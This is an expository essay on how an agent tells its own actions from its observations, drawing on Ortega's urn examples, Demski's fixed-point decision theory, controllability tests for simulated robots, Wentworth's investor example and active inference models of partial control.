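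## How an agent tells its actions from its observations

In every example so far, the agent knew which events were its own actions. The remedy removes the factor P(a | θ) only for those events, so it depends on the agent knowing which they are. Neither Bayes' rule nor the do-operator provides this knowledge.

Ortega notes that decision theory, control theory and artificial intelligence take the distinction between actions and observations for granted. He leaves three questions open. What criterion does a subject use to treat an event as an action, and how arbitrary is it? Does she have to learn that criterion like any other hypothesis? And does she gain anything by distinguishing herself from the world?

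The player with the urns can't tell afterwards, by inspecting her beliefs, whether she intervened. When she picks left, the intervention replaces her original probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 with 1, and the altered tree doesn't show what they were. It would look the same if both had been 1/2, or if the right urn had been nailed shut from the start. The pick no longer depends on the swap after the intervention, but this doesn't prove that she intervened, because with a nailed urn it would never have depended on the swap. Ortega concludes that a subject who has to learn which events are her actions can classify an event unambiguously only if none of her hypotheses offers a competing explanation.

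### What each mistake costs

Suppose somebody picks the left urn, and a ticket pays £10 if the ball is black. Either the player picked it without seeing the swap, or the assistant, who knew about the swap, picked it for her following her original instructions. In each case, the player can label the pick correctly or incorrectly.

| Who picked left | Her label | Her probability of a swap | Her price for the ticket | Its real value |
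|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player | Action | 1/2 | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| The player | Observation | 1/4 | £6.25 | £5.00 |
| The assistant | Observation | 1/4 | £6.25 | £6.25 |
| The assistant | Action | 1/2 | £5.00 | £6.25 |

If she labels her own action as an observation, she counts it as evidence when it isn't and pays £1.25 too much. She would make the opposite mistake by labelling the assistant's pick as an action, because she would then ignore real evidence and sell the ticket for £1.25 too little.

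The two mistakes are equally harmful on a single bet, but over many rounds it is worse to treat an action as an observation. Suppose the urns stay where they are and the assistant returns each ball. A player who ignores the assistant's picks still learns from the colours of the balls, only more slowly. A player who counts her own picks as evidence can get stuck in a false belief, as the imitator did with the two boxes. "Action" is therefore often the safer label in a doubtful case. But a player who labelled everything an action would learn nothing from other people's choices, which were the only evidence Ortega's universal imitator had about how to behave.

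Avoiding these losses is one thing a subject gains by telling her actions from her observations. Ortega explains the gain differently, by comparison with the immune system, which maintains the boundary between the body and foreign material by identifying what doesn't belong. Interventions similarly mark some events as the subject's own, and he suggests that without them her life would seem like a "film with no recognizable protagonist". He offers no experiment to support this psychological claim, but the losses from bad bets don't depend on it.

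### A boundary fixed in advance

Engineers usually decide what counts as an action or an observation when they build the agent. Its motor outputs are actions and its sensor inputs are observations. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this division explicit and notes that it is specific to each agent. Each agent's environment includes all the other agents, along with wind and gravity, so the same movement can be an action for one agent and an observation for another. The gate in Ortega's universal imitator is a boundary of this kind for written symbols.

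An agent with a fixed boundary still has to find out which of its observations it can affect, and correlation is a poor guide. If a robot tends to raise its arm when the room gets brighter, its light sensor readings will correlate strongly with the arm's movements, perhaps more strongly than the position of a loose joint that the arm actually moves. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) proves that such a signal can carry more information about the agent's actions than a variable the actions control does.

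The proposed solution is for the agent to experiment on itself. It runs 80 trials with a simple exploratory routine and another 80 with random actions. For each observed variable, a statistical test compares how much the variable typically changes in the two sets of trials. Random actions alter the joint's movements but do not affect the light. The agent then learns its task using only the variables that passed the test.

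Liu and colleagues tested this method on simulated robots whose sensors also delivered up to 100 irrelevant signals. In the hardest version of a running task, the robot scored 436 on average with this method and 472 when the experimenters told it which signals mattered. It scored 63 when it used every signal and 33 when it selected signals by how much information they carried about its actions. In eleven of twelve settings, the method did as well as telling the robot which signals mattered.

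However, the robot must already know which signals are its actions, or it couldn't randomise them. The experiment shows how far the robot's influence reaches from a given boundary, but not where to draw that boundary.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Abram Demski's essay *FixDT*, short for "fixed-point decision theory", describes a way to do without a list of actions. He credits the ideas mainly to Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. For example, a robot's motor could be connected to the robot's own belief about whether the motor will start. An action is then an event that responds to the agent's probability for it. Demski sees no difference in kind between typing and commanding an army, since a writer's fingers go where the writer expects and a general's troops go where the general expects.

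Instead of a prior, the agent has a function b. Given any probabilities p that the agent might adopt, b(p) is what it thinks would happen if it adopted them. Demski requires two things of the probabilities it settles on:

1. They must not refute themselves, so b(p) = p. Such a p is called a fixed point.
2. Among the fixed points, the agent takes the one with the highest expected utility.

If the event is tomorrow's rain, b(p) is the same whatever the agent believes, so there is only one fixed point and the agent has nothing to choose. In one of Demski's examples, a motor starts if the robot's probability that it will start is above 3/4. The robot can't settle on 0.9, because the motor would then be certain to start. It can settle on 1, in which case the motor starts, or on 0, in which case the motor stays off. If the robot prefers to move, it settles on 1.

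The robot needs to know how the motor is connected, and Demski doubts that it could always learn this. Suppose it is unsure between the true function and a false one that halves whatever probability it is given. With equal weights, the value of b at p = 1 is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

so 1 is no longer a fixed point. Only 0 is left. The robot expects the motor to stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so their weights never change and the motor never starts.

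If the true hypothesis had started with a weight of 0.7, the robot could have settled on a probability of about 0.82. The motor would have started, and the weight would have risen to 0.85. This only works if the starting weight exceeds 0.6.

The robot resembles the tribe that never skips its ritual, but a member of the tribe could skip the ritual as an experiment while still believing that the sun would not rise. The robot can start its motor only by believing that the motor will start, which its current beliefs rule out.

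A reader's comment on *FixDT* is more hopeful. An agent watches two switches, A and B. It controls one of them and the other is a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. If the agent gives the controlled switch a probability x of going up, the switch really goes up with probability

f(x) = 1/2 + 1/2 × ∛(2x − 1)

This exaggerates any leaning. With equal weights on the two hypotheses, the agent can settle on a 68 per cent probability of "up" for both switches, and the one it controls then goes up 85 per cent of the time. If A goes up and B goes down, that result is almost six times as probable under the hypothesis that the agent controls A. The weight of that hypothesis therefore rises from 50 to 85 per cent as the agent learns which switch it controls. In the next round, it can settle on 89 per cent for A but only 53 per cent for B.

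This depends on the switch exaggerating the agent's leanings. If the formula had a cube in place of the cube root, the switch would dampen them, and 50 per cent would be the only fixed point. Demski accepts that an agent can probably learn fixed points that attract nearby beliefs, but he worries that these may be terrible while other fixed points are wonderful. The commenter doesn't see what is wrong with settling for the ones the agent can learn, and also notes that nobody can prove that the agent learns until the theory covers a sequence of decisions, which the essay doesn't spell out.

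### Choices that depend on the whole model

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) points out that treating an intervention as uncaused leaves out the experimenter's causal model, which in practice determines which intervention she performs. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, suggests representing this influence by adding a node whose value depends on the graph that contains it.

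We can add numbers to his example of an investor. She can invest up to £1 and gets back £1.50 for every pound, so she invests the full £1. The graph has an arrow from investment to payout. A machine that always invests £1 would have the same graph and the same behaviour. Now suppose somebody fixes the payout at £1, however much is invested. The machine still invests £1, but the investor keeps her money. Her choice changed because a later part of the model changed, even though no arrow runs from payout to investment.

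An outsider can therefore recognise an action by changing what would follow from the event and seeing whether the event itself changes. The investor must know about the change, or she will invest as before and look like the machine. A positive result also shows only that the event depended on somebody's model of its consequences. To label the event as her own, the investor would have to know that the model was hers.

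### Movements that follow from predictions

Active inference is a theory of the brain in which perceiving and acting both serve to reduce one quantity, called free energy. In simple cases, free energy measures how far the senses depart from the agent's predictions. *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* (2016) applies the theory to the eyes. To look left, the brain predicts the sensations of an eye that has turned left. These predictions are false at first, and reflexes move the eye until they are true. If F is free energy and a is the action, the rule is

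da/dt = −∂F/∂a

The action keeps changing in whichever direction reduces F. *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2023) calls this "action by self-fulfilling prophecy", a common description. The idea is close to Demski's, except that the agent begins by predicting what it wants instead of comparing the available fixed points.

Some versions of the theory don't need to label actions. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) describes a controller that keeps no copy of its motor commands. It treats both its own movements and outside forces as unknown influences on what it senses.

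*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) tests how much an agent loses by not knowing what it did. Ten simulated agents knew their past actions. Another ten had to infer theirs by finding the sequence of moves that best explained their observations. Each agent had 100 attempts to learn the way to a goal in a small T-shaped maze. The agents that knew their actions succeeded consistently from the 33rd attempt, apart from a few lapses, and the others from the 36th.

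The difference is small, but it comes from a small task in which the agents could see where they were and every move had a fixed result. An agent that knew the maze could therefore usually work out its last move from its new position. The maze also had no hidden cause that could influence both the agent's move and its result, so the experiment doesn't test for self-delusion.

Demski considers borrowing the idea of predicting what one wants, but raises an objection. He imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help cause them. The network could publish figures 10 per cent below its honest forecasts to calm people. But viewers who noticed could add the 10 per cent back, and the published figures would no longer be probabilities in the usual sense.

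### When control is partial

So far, either the agent or the world has determined each event. To test the proposals on a mixed case, suppose the player with the opaque urns tosses a coin to choose a side and calls it out. Usually her call stands. But with probability r the assistant, who knows where the urns are, ignores it and picks the urn with mostly black balls. She calls "left" and gets the left urn, but doesn't know whether he took over.

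If he hasn't swapped the urns, she was certain to get the left one. If he has, she gets it only when her call stands, which has probability 1 − r. The probability of a swap is therefore

P(swap | do(call left), left urn) = (1 − r) / (2 − r)

This is 1/2 at r = 0, as for an action, and zero at r = 1, as for an observation of the assistant's choice. For values of r in between, neither label is right for "the left urn is picked". She should treat her call as the action and the urn as an observation, then apply Bayes' rule. An engineer's fixed boundary gives the correct answer if it runs between the call and the urn.

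She can also measure her control. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) defines "agency gain" as how much knowing one's own action reduces the squared error in predicting the next observation. Dividing this by the error without that knowledge gives a number from 0 to 1, which here equals (1 − r)².

| Chance that the assistant takes over | Probability of a swap | Reduction in error from knowing the call | Fixed points for "left" |
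|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 0 and 1 |
| 1/4 | 43% | 56% | 1/8 and 7/8 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 25% | 1/4 and 3/4 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1/2 only |

This measure would mislead her if her calls shared a hidden cause with the urns. If she had a hint about the swap, for example, her call would help predict the urn even when the assistant always took over. The coin toss rules this out, as random actions do for Liu and colleagues. Their test would count the urn as something she controls for any r below 1. In a further analysis, they relax their assumption that control is all or nothing, but the method still gives a yes or no for each variable.

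The last column of the table applies Demski's theory, assuming that the agent calls "left" if her probability of getting the left urn is above 1/2, and "right" otherwise. The distance between the fixed points is 1 − r, so the theory allows for degrees of control. But the result depends heavily on how her beliefs produce her calls. If she called "left" with a probability equal to her belief, even a tiny r would leave 1/2 as the only fixed point, so she would have no other fixed point to choose.

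Wentworth's test, as it stands, doesn't measure degrees of control. If black balls began to lose money, the player and the assistant might both choose differently, so the urn depends on two people's models.

Active inference handles partial control by compromise. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015) describes an agent that tries to move its arm and finds that something restricts it. The agent moves as far as it can and revises its prediction to fit. Suppose it wants its hand 10 centimetres forward, and let y be the hand's sensed position and μ (mu) the predicted one. A simple version of free energy is

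F = (y − μ)² + (μ − 10)²

If the arm is free, y and μ both reach 10. If a strap stops the hand at 4, F is smallest at μ = 7. The agent has adjusted to the strap, but it believes its hand is 3 centimetres further forward than it is, because μ serves as both a goal and a belief.

The player with the urns can learn how much control she has without this confusion by tossing a coin to choose each call. The urn will then differ from her call in a fraction r/2 of the rounds, so a mismatch in one round out of eight suggests that r is about 1/4. This partly answers Ortega's question about learning the criterion, because she can learn how much her calls control the urn as an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, provided that she already counts the calls as her own. If she sometimes said "right" when she meant "left", she could treat the word as an observation too and her intention as the action, but she would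 still have to start from some event that she counts as her own.
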